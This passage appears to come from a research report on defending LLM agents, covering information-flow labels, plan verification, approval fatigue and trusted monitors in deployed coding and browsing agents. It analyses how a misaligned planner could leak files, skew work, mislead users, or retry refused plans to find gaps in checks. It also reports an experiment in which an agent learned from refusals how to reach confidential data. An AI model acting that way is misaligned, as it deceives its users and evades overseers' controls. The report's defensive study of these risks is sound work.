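Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, accept cautious labels and focus on what an agent can do after a refusal. They prove that if a call fails because the context is too untrusted or a recipient lacks permission, reading more data can never fix it. Their enforcement layer therefore searches the exceptions the operator has registered and reports which would allow the call. These include rulings, in which an authority such as a manager approves that exact call once, and registered programs that remove secrets from the data.

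The agent can also avoid the problem by reading untrusted data in a temporary copy of itself, which the paper calls a child branch. In the paper's example, a support agent has to take details from a public web page and then update an internal database:

1. The agent opens a branch, which starts with the conversation so far and its current label. It fixes the form of the answer in advance: a ticket number, a severity from a set list and a component from a set list.
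2. The branch reads the page, and its own label becomes untrusted.
3. The enforcement layer checks that the answer has the right form, passes on the three values and discards the rest of the branch's conversation.
4. The original agent, which never saw the page, can still update the database.

The branch does much the same job as a worker, but the agent creates it only when needed. The check covers only the form of the answer, so a corrupted branch can still report "low" for a severe fault. The operator has to decide whether to treat such values as trusted. Even an answer chosen from a fixed list can reveal a few bits of a secret.

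APPA treats the model as untrusted and proves that it can't forge a ruling or widen an authority's powers. This report applies that guarantee to the salary file. If the email tool requires every recipient to be a permitted reader, the emails to Mallory and Dana both need a ruling, even if the planner's context is trusted. The person giving the ruling sees the real address and can approve only the one to Dana. FIDES, under a policy that accepts either rule, would let both through. APPA still has the other gap, because the context's label falls only when data comes in. A misaligned planner that has read nothing untrusted can therefore delete a folder unless the operator requires approval for that tool.

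The paper tests APPA with GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash. On Bench-Corp, a set of 20 long office tasks written for the paper, APPA completed 88% to 90% of runs, depending on the model, and no attack succeeded. Removing the suggested exceptions from the Luna version cut completion to 35.0%, and removing child branches instead cut it to 56.5%. Two configurations based on FIDES completed 36% to 46%, but the policies Kravchenko and colleagues wrote for them didn't express several constraints that Bench-Corp tests. On an existing benchmark, AgentThreatBench, one of those configurations scored 72.5% with DeepSeek under ordinary prompting, compared with 64.2% for APPA.

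Kravchenko and colleagues left out AgentDojo because current models resist its attacks without any defence, and because its tasks are short and seldom continue after the agent reads something untrusted. The second reason suggests that label explosion is a bigger problem in long-running work than AgentDojo results show.

### Approval fatigue

Rulings, approvals and endorsements depend on someone paying attention. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue as the point at which people stop looking closely at what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the researchers replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17%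 early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic published these figures to support replacing most human approvals with an automated check. The testers also had less reason to be careful because they were working in a test environment rather than on their own projects. But independent evidence also suggests that users often review requests poorly. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. Users had approved actions automatically in 80 of these cases, and the request didn't make clear what the command would do in 31, with some overlap. According to *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), experienced users of the same coding agent turn on automatic approval more often but also interrupt the agent more often, so some of their attention may have moved from answering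 requests to watching the work.

Defenders of flow rules reply that the rules reduce the number of approval requests, so people can pay more attention to the rest. Kolluri and colleagues' results support this, at least for GPT-5, where PRUDENTIA cut the approval load from 52.0 to 7.3. Software that compares labels also doesn't tire. But Kolluri and colleagues add that flow rules can replace human approval only as a defence against attackers, because the rules don't catch a model that misunderstands its task. The same limit applies to a misaligned planner. Many of the approvals that PRUDENTIA avoids are for calls made in a trusted context, and a misaligned planner could do harm through those calls.

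### The cost of labelling the planner untrusted

None of these benchmark studies measures what happens if the enforcement layer treats the planner itself as an untrusted source. Muruaga's test comes closest, but it inserts harmful calls without changing the planner's label.

The following range for the approval load is this report's own rough estimate, based on Kolluri and colleagues' figures. When the planner is labelled untrusted, every consequential call needs approval unless it sends data to permitted readers. The load should therefore be at least that of the basic agent with flow rules, which also lets calls through when the context is trusted. It should be at most that of the basic agent when every consequential call needs approval. Both figures come from the same runs, so they are directly comparable.

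| Model | HITL load, planner trusted (PRUDENTIA) | HITL load, planner untrusted (estimate) | TCR@0, planner trusted (PRUDENTIA) | TCR@0, planner untrusted (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.8 | 39.4–59.4 | 42.5% | 28.0–38.4% |
| o3-mini | 16.4 | 32.4–48.2 | 59.1% | 24.3–35.5% |
| o4-mini | 19.2 | 34.6–48.6 | 59.4% | 32.8–42.5% |
| GPT-5 | 7.3 | 40.4–52.0 | 72.7% | 35.1–43.4% |

With GPT-5, distrusting the planner would require roughly five to seven times as many interruptions and would cut the share of tasks the agent finishes alone by nearly half or slightly more. The gap is widest for the strongest model because it is best at avoiding interruptions when the system trusts it. On WASP, where clicking and typing count as consequential and only the trusted-action rule applies, approvals per task would rise from zero to the basic agent's range of 1.0–3.7. These estimates assume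 the agent would make the same calls as the basic one. An agent that hides data in variables would make somewhat different calls and might complete more tasks.

GPT-5 needs an estimated 0.6 to 0.7 approvals per completed AgentDojo task, compared with 0.1 for PRUDENTIA. At the GPT-5 rate, an assistant that handled 100 such tasks a day would ask for 60 to 70 approvals. If office workers behaved like Anthropic's testers, by the end of the day they would be refusing only about one dangerous request in twenty.

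Tallam and Miller suggest saving users' attention by matching approval to risk: harmless reads go through, changes within the user's own files need a light confirmation, and payments and outgoing messages need strong approval. Another option is to ask less often. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes systems that replace step-by-step requests with a single decision about a whole plan. Anthropic's users reject 39% of the plans they see but only 3% of individual requests. Some of those rejections probably reflect a change of mind rather than a danger the user spotted, but they suggest that people read plans before answering.

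## Can a plan be checked before it runs?

People or software can review a whole plan before an agent acts. Several systems check plans or actions against rules about data, procedure or scope. Many of these checks still work if the planner is misaligned, because they examine what it proposes regardless of why. But they cannot establish that a plan serves the user's purpose.

### What a complete plan offers an inspector

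FIDES has no complete plan to inspect, because its planner decides as it goes. CaMeL and Girrens and Wang's SPA system both have one.

SPA's plans use a deliberately small language. A plan is a list of steps, and each step does one of six things: load a stored result, call a tool, put a question to the worker, show something to the user, branch on a condition, or repeat some steps for each item in a list. A step's inputs can only be fixed values or references to earlier results. A plan can't do arithmetic, join pieces of text or define functions, and each condition makes one simple comparison. The language can't express every task, but a short checking program can list everything a step depends on just by reading it. If plans were written in an ordinary programming language, the checking program would also have to work out what each function does with its inputs.

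An interpreter then carries out the accepted plan exactly. It can't add, remove or reorder steps, so what an inspector establishes about the plan's steps also holds for the run. SPA and CaMeL also track where each value came from, so a rule can depend on a value's origin as well as the value itself.

### Checking labels across the whole plan

SPA's check goes through the plan from top to bottom and works out the label of every value before any of the values exist. In the notation used earlier, the label of a step s that uses values x₁ to xₙ is

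label(s) = pc ⊔ label(x₁) ⊔ … ⊔ label(xₙ).

The pc, short for "program counter", is the label of the conditions that led to the step. Each tool's policy sets the most confidential data the tool may receive and the least trusted data it may accept. SPA rejects the whole plan if any call violates its tool's policy.

The pc term catches implicit flows, which FIDES lets through. The table, which is this report's own illustration, uses the earlier plan that has the worker check whether a salary is above £100,000 and then posts one of two public pages depending on the answer.

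| Step | Confidentiality label | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch the salary file | Result is secret | Allow |
| Ask the worker whether the salary is above £100,000 | Answer is secret | Allow |
| Branch on the answer | pc becomes secret | No tool call to check |
| If yes, post page A | Secret, because of pc | Refuse |
| If no, post page B | Secret, because of pc | Refuse |

SPA rejects the plan before anyone opens the salary file. The planner never sees tool results or stored values, so it also can't encode a salary in the plan's wording. A small leak may remain because the interpreter stops when a step fails, so an observer might learn something from how far the run got.

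The check does much less to ensure that the planner's choices are sound. Girrens and Wang's threat model covers hostile tools and hostile content, but excludes alignment failures that arise independently of information flow. By default, any fixed value that the planner writes into the plan gets the same trusted label as the user's request. In this report's salary file example, a misaligned planner could write in Mallory's address, and the address would count as trusted. SPA's policies apply to tools and not to individual recipients, so the plan passes if the email tool may receive confidential data. If the tool may not, SPA blocks the plan but also refuses to send the file to HR. A plan to delete the user's calendar passes because it uses neither secret nor untrusted data.

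SPA lets operators define their own trust levels, so they could assign a lower level to values the planner writes. This would apply the earlier repair, which lists the planner as a possible writer, to a complete plan.

Girrens and Wang tested only resistance to outside attackers. They ran 949 attacks on AgentDojo tasks, with GPT-5.4-nano, a small model, as both planner and worker. When the system committed to a plan in advance, four attacks succeeded (0.4%), all on the same banking task. Adding the label check reduced that to zero, but it also cut the number of completed tasks by nearly half. Because so few attacks were left to stop, the test shows more about how many tasks the check loses than about how much protection it adds.

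### Proving that a plan follows procedure

Confidentiality and integrity labels can't express a rule such as "before cancelling a booking, check that the passenger hasn't already flown". *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) verifies rules of this kind. It addresses planners that make mistakes, and its threat model has no attacker.

A Soteria plan is a set of states connected by tool calls, with conditions called guards that determine which call comes next. Soteria translates the plan into Dafny, a language with an automated verifier, and tries to prove three properties of every possible path. Σ(s) is everything known about the plan's variables when the plan reaches state s.

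- Tool conditions: Σ(s) ∧ g ⇒ P. Whenever guard g lets a call go ahead, the call satisfies the tool's precondition P.
- Progress: Σ(s) ⇒ g₁ ∨ … ∨ gₙ. At least one guard is always true, so the plan can't get stuck. Soteria also checks that every state is reachable.
- Policy: every completed path obeys the rules about which calls must come before others and where their inputs must come from.

In He and colleagues' example, a plan looks up a booking, works out how long ago the customer made it, and cancels it if that was within 24 hours. The airline's policy also requires checking that none of the booked flights has been flown. No path through the plan includes that check, so the proof fails and Soteria rejects the plan before touching the booking.

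Rules about where inputs come from are particularly useful against a misaligned planner. One airline rule requires a refund amount to depend on an earlier lookup of the same reservation, so the planner can't simply make up a figure. By default, SPA would treat a made-up figure as trusted. But the rule requires only dependence, so by this report's reading, the price from the lookup plus £500 would satisfy it unless another rule fixed the exact amount.

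He and colleagues tested Soteria on 207 tasks in airline service, retail service, and file and document work, with four models. With Soteria, the agents broke no rules in any run, while no alternative in any comparison kept them within the rules in more than 93% of tasks. Soteria also helped the agents finish their work. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 88.0% of the airline tasks without a violation, compared with 56.0% under the best alternative. On the file and document tasks, the figures were 18.6% and 11.6%.

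Plan verification accounted for only a small part of the safety result when He and colleagues added Soteria's components one at a time on the 50 airline tasks.

| Configuration | Violations with GPT-5.4-mini | Violations with Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Plan without verification | 13 | 27 |
| Plan with verification | 10 | 24 |
| Verification plus reusable sub-plans | 12 | 22 |
| All of these plus a runtime monitor | 0 | 0 |

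By default, Soteria gives the plan to a language model as guidance, and the model may depart from it. If verification still fails after several retries, Soteria uses the best partly verified plan. The last row adds ordinary software that checks each call against the same rules just before it runs. He and colleagues count violations of those same rules, so this software should always bring the count to zero if it works correctly. If the planner may be misaligned, a verified plan needs an interpreter that follows it exactly, as SPA's does. Soteria also has a strict mode that permits only the calls listed in a fully verified plan.

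The proofs don't depend on the planner's motives, so they would also hold for a misaligned planner. But the rules describe how to cancel a booking, and they may not determine which booking to cancel. If the user has two eligible bookings, a planner could follow the rules and still cancel the wrong one.

### Requiring a proof before each action

*Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats the model itself as the adversary. The paper assumes that the model may be "inherently misaligned", knows all the rules and how the checker works, and can split a harmful aim into harmless-looking steps. It also assumes that the model can't bypass the checker or rewrite the rules.

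The approach comes from proof-carrying code, which Necula proposed in 1997. Whoever supplies a program also supplies a proof that it is safe, and the host only has to check the proof. Wu and colleagues' agent submits a proof with each action too, but the guardrail ignores it, because a model could submit a proof that doesn't match the action. The guardrail instead builds its own formula from the action's actual parameters:

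C = (current state) ∧ (effect of the action) ∧ (safety rules).

A program called Z3 then searches for values that make C true. If there are none, the action contradicts the state or a rule, and the guardrail blocks it.

One of their scenarios has a transfer limit of 500 a day. To use this report's own amounts, suppose an agent tries to send 200 three times in one day. The third transfer would bring the total to 600, but the rule requires it to be at most 500. No values satisfy both constraints, so the guardrail blocks the transfer. A checker that looked at each transfer separately would allow all three.

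Wu and colleagues say their experiments illustrate the mechanism and are not a benchmark. In the transfer scenario, the guardrail classified every sequence correctly for the five models that produced usable runs. Access rules that ignored earlier steps were right half the time for four of the five models, and a language model used as a judge was right between 43.3% and 100% of the time. Each solver check took 0.44 milliseconds on average.

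The test can pass an unsafe action when the state and the action leave a relevant value open (this is our own observation). Finding values that satisfy C shows only that the action could comply with the rules, not that it must. For example, if the formula doesn't specify which account a nickname refers to, the solver may choose a harmless one. A proof of safety would have to show that no possible outcome breaks a rule. The two tests give the same answer when the state and the action fix every relevant value, as they do in the transfer scenario.

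*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) uses the proof-checking language Lean to control file operations. Each tool has a condition that must hold before the action and another that must hold after it. The certificates form a chain in which each action must start from the state the previous one left.

Koomullil planned to test the system with prompt injections, but GPT-5 refused more than 95% of them in a trial run, so he inserted 18 unsafe actions directly into the agent's runs instead. This makes the result more relevant to misalignment, because it doesn't depend on why an agent would propose an unsafe action. The Lean-checked gate blocked 12 of the 18 (67%), and a list of forbidden patterns blocked 28%. Neither blocked any of the six legitimate destructive actions.

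Koomullil had set a target of 95%. The six unsafe actions that got through satisfied every rule in force. Five were deletions within an allowance of five, and the sixth moved a recently changed file, which the rules for moving files did not forbid. The proofs were sound, but the rules didn't cover everything Koomullil had classed as unsafe.

Both systems check actions one at a time because they need to know the current state. Given a complete plan, a solver can check several steps together, but only if it can predict what each tool will return.

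### Comparing the plan with a second plan

The checks so far need rules that someone has written in advance. Gong and Deng (2026), in *PlanGuard*, derive the standard from the user's request. A second model, the isolated planner, sees only the request and the list of tools, and writes down the actions it would expect. PlanGuard then compares each action the agent attempts with that reference list:

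1. If the tool and its arguments match an entry exactly, the action goes ahead.
2. If the tool isn't on the list, PlanGuard blocks the action.
3. If the tool is on the list but the arguments differ, another model call decides whether the difference is harmless, such as "lastweek" in place of "last_week".

Gong and Deng assume a trusted user and consider only indirect prompt injection. They tested PlanGuard on 1,054 cases from the InjecAgent benchmark and made the agent unusually easy to hijack by instructing it to obey any command in a tool's output. Attacks succeeded in 72.8% of cases without PlanGuard and in none with it. PlanGuard wrongly blocked 1.49% of legitimate actions. Without the third step, it would have blocked 27% in one group of tasks and 38% in the other.

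DeepSeek-V3.2 served as both the agent and the isolated planner. That is reasonable in a test of prompt injection, because only the agent reads the hostile text. When the planner may be misaligned, the comparison works only if the second planner is independent of the first. Suppose, for example, that each planner adds the same harmful action to 1% of its plans. If they do so independently, both include it in 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 0.01%, of cases. If they are copies of one model and respond to the same feature of the request, both may include it in the full 1%, and the comparison catches none of those cases.

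The problem would be worse in a design like CaMeL, where the main planner already sees little beyond the request, so two copies of one model would have the same weights and nearly the same input. A differently trained model would be a better check, but it would also phrase and order harmless plans differently, so false alarms would probably increase. Gong and Deng did not test this.

In PlanGuard's third step, the deciding model reads the agent's own reasoning, so a misaligned planner could give it a persuasive excuse. The isolated planner also can't predict values that the request leaves out. Given the request "pay the bill in the email", it can predict a payment but not the right account, as Gong and Deng acknowledge.

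### Signed records of where values came from

Most agents pass an action through several pieces of software before it takes effect, and information can get lost on the way. *CONTINUITY* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) gives the example of a gateway that approves a payment to "merchant 9". A later component, the adapter, looks up the merchant's bank account number and adds it to the payment. If the adapter substitutes an attacker's account number and signs the result, the signature is genuine, but it proves only which component produced the number, not that the number belongs to merchant 9.

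Continuity, their system, treats the planner as an adversary that may propose anything. Every action must come with a chain of signed records that separate software can check:

- A grant states who authorised the task, which tools it may use, its limits and when it expires.
- A provenance record names the source of each important value and includes a hash of the value, a short code that would almost certainly change if the value did.
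- A receipt from each component identifies what it received, what it passed on and what it changed. For a change such as the merchant lookup, a trusted directory must also sign the match between name and account.
- A permit covers one exact action, and the component that carries out the action accepts it only once.

With every control in place, none of the 2,560 attacks in Zheng and Yang's tests caused a harmful effect, and all 700 legitimate tasks went ahead. The best combination that left out at least one control let 65.6% of the attacks through. Zheng and Yang, who founded the security company ZAST.AI, generated the attacks from 32 types of fault they had defined themselves, and the tests did not involve a language model. They present the result as evidence that the software meets its specification, not as an estimate of how often real attacks would succeed.

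After something goes wrong, an investigator could also use the records to answer questions that Zheng and Yang list, such as which grant authorised the task, which source supplied a value and which component changed a destination. This report applies the idea to misaligned planners. If the agent sent a confidential file to the wrong person, for example, the investigator could use the enforcement layer's record to find where the recipient's address came from.

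| Recorded source of the address | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| An incoming email | An outsider may have hijacked the planner |
| The user's address book | The planner picked the wrong entry, by mistake or on purpose |
| No source outside the planner | The planner produced the address itself, by mistake or on purpose |

With only one record, investigators can't tell a mistake from a harmful aim, but with many they might. Every copy of the planner has the same weights, so they could search other sessions for similar cases. A single file sent to the wrong Bob is probably an error, but fifty files sent to different people at the same competitor probably aren't. The enforcement layer has to write these records. SPA attaches a note stating the purpose of each tool call and worker question, but the planner writes that note, so it is only the planner's own account.

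A record of sources can also improve the check before a plan runs. It could distinguish the email to Mallory from the one to Dana, the accountant, which FIDES's labels could not do. Software that searched the user's request for each address would find Dana's but not Mallory's. A rule that recipients must come from the request or an approved address book would therefore allow the email to Dana and block the one to Mallory. The rule would not help if the request mentioned both addresses and the planner chose the wrong one.

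Signed records can also preserve a false statement. If the trusted directory lists the wrong account for merchant 9, Continuity will carry that account unchanged through to the payment. Zheng and Yang add that the surrounding software must record everything the planner reads, and their prototype does not verify that it does.

### Whether to report refusals to the planner

When a plan fails a check, the system can tell the planner why and ask for another plan, or it can stop. SPA stops: it calls the planner once per request and never reports the result of the check back to it. Girrens and Wang argue that the planner could otherwise revise an unsafe plan slightly after each refusal until it passed.

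A short calculation shows the danger of repeated attempts. Suppose a checker wrongly passes 2% of bad plans, and a misaligned planner keeps submitting bad plans. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n plans passes is

1 − 0.98ⁿ.

| Attempts | Chance that at least one bad plan passes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 9 | 17% |
| 20 | 33% |
| 50 | 64% |

Soteria reports failures to its planner and allows eight retries, for nine attempts in all. The formula assumes that the planner learns nothing from a refusal. If the checker gives reasons, the planner can use them to choose its next attempt, and the real chance may be higher. A checker based on logic makes no random errors, so it will refuse an identical plan again. Its equivalent of the 2% is a gap in the rules, which explanations could help a planner find.

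Wu and colleagues' second experiment shows an agent learning in this way. They told Kimi K2.5 to move confidential data out of a simulated company network. Over several rounds, the agent used the refusals to work out when the rules would let it read the data, and it read the data in the sixth round. It never got the data out, because another rule blocked access to the public internet for any session that had read confidential material. That rule had no gap to exploit, and the agent gave up after 12 rounds.

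Ordinary agents may also respond badly to refusals. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, highlights an experiment in which agents carried out transactions for users. The enforcement software stopped up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents finished fewer than one task in twenty correctly and without a violation, because they often found another unsafe route after a refusal. The review stresses that this result comes from a single study that nobody has replicated.

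The argument for feedback is that most refused plans come from planners with no bad intentions. In one of Soteria's tests, 48.5% of plans passed on the first attempt and 95.6% passed within the retry limit, so stopping at the first failure would have discarded nearly half the plans. APPA's completion rate also fell sharply when the agent no longer received suggestions for resolving a refusal.

As a compromise, this report suggests handling different kinds of failure separately. When Soteria's planner could use reusable sub-plans, most of the remaining failures were errors in the plan's form, such as code that Dafny could not read. The enforcement layer could safely return many of these errors to the planner and send policy failures to the operator.

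Withholding the reasons doesn't by itself limit the number of attempts, because the planner can try again with each new request. With twenty requests it can make twenty attempts, and the chance that a bad plan gets through is again 33%. If the operator withdrew the planner after its first refused bad plan, that chance would fall to 2%, because a bad plan would have to pass on the first attempt. In practice, it is hard to tell which refused plans were bad. SPA's label check stopped about 53% of runs with a planner that nobody suspected, so an office with 1,000 similar requests a day would have about 530 refusals to look through.

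### Plans that satisfy every rule

A check is reliable only if its rules are correct. A verifier given the wrong rule can correctly prove that a harmful plan obeys it, and translating requirements into formal rules is error-prone. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark in which GPT-4o translated descriptions of planning problems into a formal language. Its output was valid in form 96.1% of the time but described the right problem only 24.8% of the time. The best specially trained model reached 34.2%. In a study by He and colleagues, people reviewed the rules, but the researchers still found missing and wrongly encoded ones when they audited their results.

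Even correct rules can miss unsafe behaviour. Wu and colleagues point out that their guardrail proves that no stated rule is violated, not that the behaviour is safe. A planner that knows the rules can look for harmful actions they don't cover.

Some harms would be difficult to express as a rule. In an example made up for this report, a user asks the agent to compare bids from three suppliers and send a recommendation to the finance team. A misaligned planner that favours one supplier tells the worker to give the most weight to delivery time, which is that supplier's strength. The finance team is allowed to read all the bids, every tool's conditions are met, and no rule forbids the email. A second planner might also expect the same tool calls. Anyone can read the instruction in the plan, but recognising it as a problem requires knowing what the user cares about.

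## How can a trusted monitor be combined with information-flow control?

A trusted monitor could catch the skewed supplier comparison by reading the planner's instruction to the worker, because the user never asked for delivery time to come first. The enforcement layer cannot do this because it works only from labels. A combined system can therefore use flow rules to control where data may go and a monitor to judge whether the agent's actions serve the user's purpose.

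### Harms that flow rules cannot detect

The supplier comparison is an example of work that serves the wrong purpose. A planner can also do poor work, such as leaving a wrong formula in a budget spreadsheet that only the user will open. It can also mislead the user. If the user asks whether a contract has a penalty for leaving early, the planner might answer no although the worker found one. There is no tool call to refuse, and the user, who is the only recipient of the answer, is allowed to read the contract anyway. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* limits its argument to the points where an agent accesses protected resources, such as files and networks, which do not include an answer on the user's screen.

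Researchers use control protocols to get useful work from a model that may be acting against its operators. A protocol generally specifies which of the untrusted model's actions a trusted monitor examines, what happens when the monitor finds one suspicious, and how to allocate limited human review. Information-flow control can help because ordinary software sorts the actions and records where their values came from before the monitor reads anything.

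### The monitor as an endorser

Once the enforcement layer lists the planner as a possible writer of its own calls, every payment, deletion or release to a new reader must wait for an authorised approver. Human approvers get tired and are expensive to employ, so an operator might use a monitor instead. This report's own derivation, given below, shows how that affects the labels.

A verdict carries the influence of the monitor and of everything the monitor read:

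W(verdict) = {monitor} ∪ (writers of everything the monitor read)

Endorsement removes the planner from the call's possible writers and adds the verdict's:

W(endorsed call) = (W(call) without the planner) ∪ W(verdict)

If the monitor read only the developer's policy and the user's request, the call it endorses has the writers {developer, user, monitor}. The call passes the trusted-action rule if the operator accepts the monitor as a source for that tool. The label then shows that the operator is trusting the monitor instead of the planner. If the monitor also read the planner's explanation, the set of writers includes the planner too, and if it read a web page that Mallory can edit, the set includes Mallory.

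But the monitor has to read the call it is judging, and the planner wrote that call, so the formula, applied strictly, puts the planner back in the label every time. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a formal language for agents with labels, has a rule with this effect. If untrusted data influenced the decision to endorse a value, the endorsement runs but the value stays untrusted.

The operator can avoid this problem only by making an exception for the call itself, which assumes that the monitor would correctly judge any call the planner gave it. That assumption is plausible for "pay £40 to the caterer named in the request", but much less so for a call with three pages of the planner's prose attached.

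Endorsing a call does not declassify the data in it. In the LLMbda calculus, for example, endorsing a secret password leaves it secret. An operator can therefore let the monitor endorse calendar changes and small payments, while a person decides whether a salary file may go to a new reader.

### What the monitor should read

More context helps a monitor judge an action, but each addition gives someone a chance to influence the judgement.

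A trusted monitor needs to see at least the user's request and the proposed action. With these, it can recognize that a request for a meeting agenda does not call for emailing a salary file. But neither input shows where a value came from, so the monitor may be unable to tell whether the planner found an account number on an invoice or made it up.

The enforcement layer can fill that gap with structured fields instead of free text. For a payment, the fields might record whether the account number appears in the user's request, which file it came from if not, and whether the user has paid this account before. Ordinary software fills them in, so neither an outsider nor the planner can word them persuasively. Some fields still need care, such as an email's subject line, because the planner chooses the words.

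A monitor usually needs much or all of the record to judge quality. For example, it needs the contract to detect that the claim "there is no penalty clause" is false. But an outsider may have written the contract and could have included text aimed at the monitor. The full record also contains the planner's commentary, which could include excuses.

*Sapien*, a system from Google (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), offers a compromise by using a model to judge only particular questions that code cannot decide. A language model writes a policy for each task from the user's request, and the system checks every tool call against that policy. Most checks are ordinary code, but when code cannot decide, the policy may put one yes-or-no question to the judge. If the user asks for a summary of `notes.md` to go to Alice, the judge receives the notes and the draft email, and answers whether the email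 faithfully summarises the notes. It does not see the rest of the agent's history, which reduces the amount of hostile text that can reach it, although the notes themselves could still contain some.

An operator could also run two monitors with different powers (this report's own suggestion). The first endorses tool calls and reads only the request, the call and the structured fields. The second reads documents and drafts to look for poor or misleading work, but it can only raise objections. Hostile text could trick the second monitor into withholding an objection or raising a needless one, but could not get a call approved.

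### Chrome's User Alignment Critic and origin sets

Google has deployed the most sparing kind of monitor alongside a simple form of flow control. Chrome's browsing agent carries out tasks such as finding a T-shirt and adding it to a shopping cart. Its planner, a Gemini model, reads web pages directly, so a hostile page can hijack it. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes the monitor, called the User Alignment Critic, as a second model also built with Gemini and partly inspired by the dual-LLM pattern and CaMeL.

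The critic runs after the planner chooses each action and before the browser carries it out. It receives metadata about the action but no unfiltered web content, and decides whether the action serves the user's stated goal. Parker acknowledges that the critic has less context than the planner, but argues that its job is simpler because it only approves or rejects. When the critic rejects an action, it sends feedback to the planner, which tries a different plan. After repeated failures, the planner can hand control back to the user.

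Agent Origin Sets limit where data can go. An origin is roughly a single website, and browsers normally stop one site's code from reading another's data. An agent that works across sites while logged in to several of them could carry data from one to another and undo that protection. In Google's design, each task therefore has two lists:

- Read-only origins, whose content the agent may read.
- Read-writable origins, where it may also click and type.

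Chrome withholds content from every other origin, including ads embedded in a page the agent is reading, and lets data pass only to the writable origins. The planner may propose a new origin, but it must be approved by a separate gating function, which never reads untrusted web content either. Because a web address can carry private information, a fixed check restricts addresses written by the model to known public ones. Google first shipped a simpler version that tracked only the read-writable list.

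Chrome's rule is much coarser than FIDES's labels. Within the lists, it treats a private document and a shop's opening hours alike, whereas FIDES would check whether the recipient is permitted to read each one. The lists also depend partly on a model's judgement, because a variant of the critic decides whether a new site is relevant to the task. The browser then enforces the lists in ordinary code.

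Chrome also asks the user to confirm the most consequential steps. The agent needs confirmation before it visits certain banking or medical sites or signs in with a saved password, and it tries to pause before purchases, payments and messages.

Parker presents these defenses mainly as protection against indirect prompt injection. For that threat, it makes sense to build the planner and critic from related models, because the hostile page reaches only the planner. Google calls the critic a "high-trust system component" because it has not read the page, which is what designers of isolation systems mean by trust. If the Gemini planner had acquired bad aims in training, a critic built on Gemini might share them, and its feedback would help the planner reword a rejected action. The origin lists and fixed confirmations would still apply.

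*Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, August 2026) describes the critic in the business version of Chrome as still reading only an action's metadata. Neither Google account gives figures for how often the critic stops a harmful action or blocks a harmless one.

### What Claude Code's classifier reads

In the auto mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a second model monitors the agent by judging its riskier tool calls before they run. Claude Code has no separate worker and does not track information-flow labels. Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous: overeagerness, honest mistakes, prompt injection and a misaligned model with a goal of its own. In March 2026, Anthropic said that it did not see misaligned models pursuing their own goals in practice, and it tuned the monitor for overeagerness and honest mistakes.

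The classifier reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, because software strips out everything else. Removing tool outputs keeps most hostile text away from the classifier. Removing the agent's prose prevents the agent from justifying its actions to the classifier, for example by claiming that the user had implicitly approved a deletion.

In Anthropic's tests, adding the agent's messages and the tool outputs made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions, perhaps because a longer transcript is harder to read and exposes the classifier to more of the agent's framing. When the classifier saw only tool calls, it let the fewest dangerous actions through but blocked actions the user had plainly asked for. In this case, the user's own words were the only added context that improved the classifier's judgement.

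Labels could supply some of the information missing from the stripped record. If the agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never named that job, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent found the name in a search or invented it. Anthropic accepts this limitation in return for resistance to prompt injection. An enforcement layer like FIDES's or CaMeL's tracks the origins of values, so it could give the classifier the source of "abc123" as a field without showing it any tool output.

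Anthropic has since moved some way towards structured fields. In a two-week pilot, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more information about the environment, such as whether a code repository is public or contains unsaved work. According to Anthropic, the share of attacks the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic never had access to, the classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

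According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the company's coding agent, Codex, by contrast, has a reviewing model that reads a compact transcript of the user's messages, the agent's visible updates and relevant tool outputs, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. The reviewer can also run read-only checks.

| Monitor | Reads the agent's prose? | Reads outside text? | What the agent receives after a refusal |
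|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome's critic | No | No unfiltered web content | Feedback for a new plan |
| Claude Code's classifier | No | No tool outputs | The reason, and an instruction to find a safer path |
| Codex's reviewer | Visible updates only | Relevant tool outputs | A rationale, and an instruction to find a safer path |

A July 2026 test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs does not settle which choice is better. None of the 720 prompt-injection attempts against each of three Claude models in auto mode succeeded, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review. But the underlying models also differed greatly with no reviewer at all: attackers succeeded 0.09% of the time on average against the Claude models and 19.03% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI has also changed its reviewer since the test.

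When one agent delegates a task to a subagent, the subagent receives its instructions where the user's message would normally be, so whatever it does looks authorised. Anthropic therefore has the classifier check the task when it is delegated. A planner's instructions to a worker deserve the same check. In the supplier comparison, the harmful choice was an instruction to the worker, which an operator might see no reason to monitor because it has no tools.

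### Why the verdict should be narrow

The three deployed systems and Sapien return an explanation with each refusal, and Sapien also returns the source code of the failed check. *KAIJU* (2026), another design for controlling agents, reports only that a step failed, for much the same reason that SPA withholds the result of its check from the planner.

A planner–worker system has another reason to withhold the monitor's explanation from the planner. In CaMeL or FIDES, the enforcement layer keeps outside text away from the planner. If a monitor read a hostile document and then wrote advice to the planner, an instruction in the document could still reach the planner through that advice. Codex loses little isolation by showing a reviewer's comments to its main agent, because that agent already reads the same tool outputs as the reviewer.

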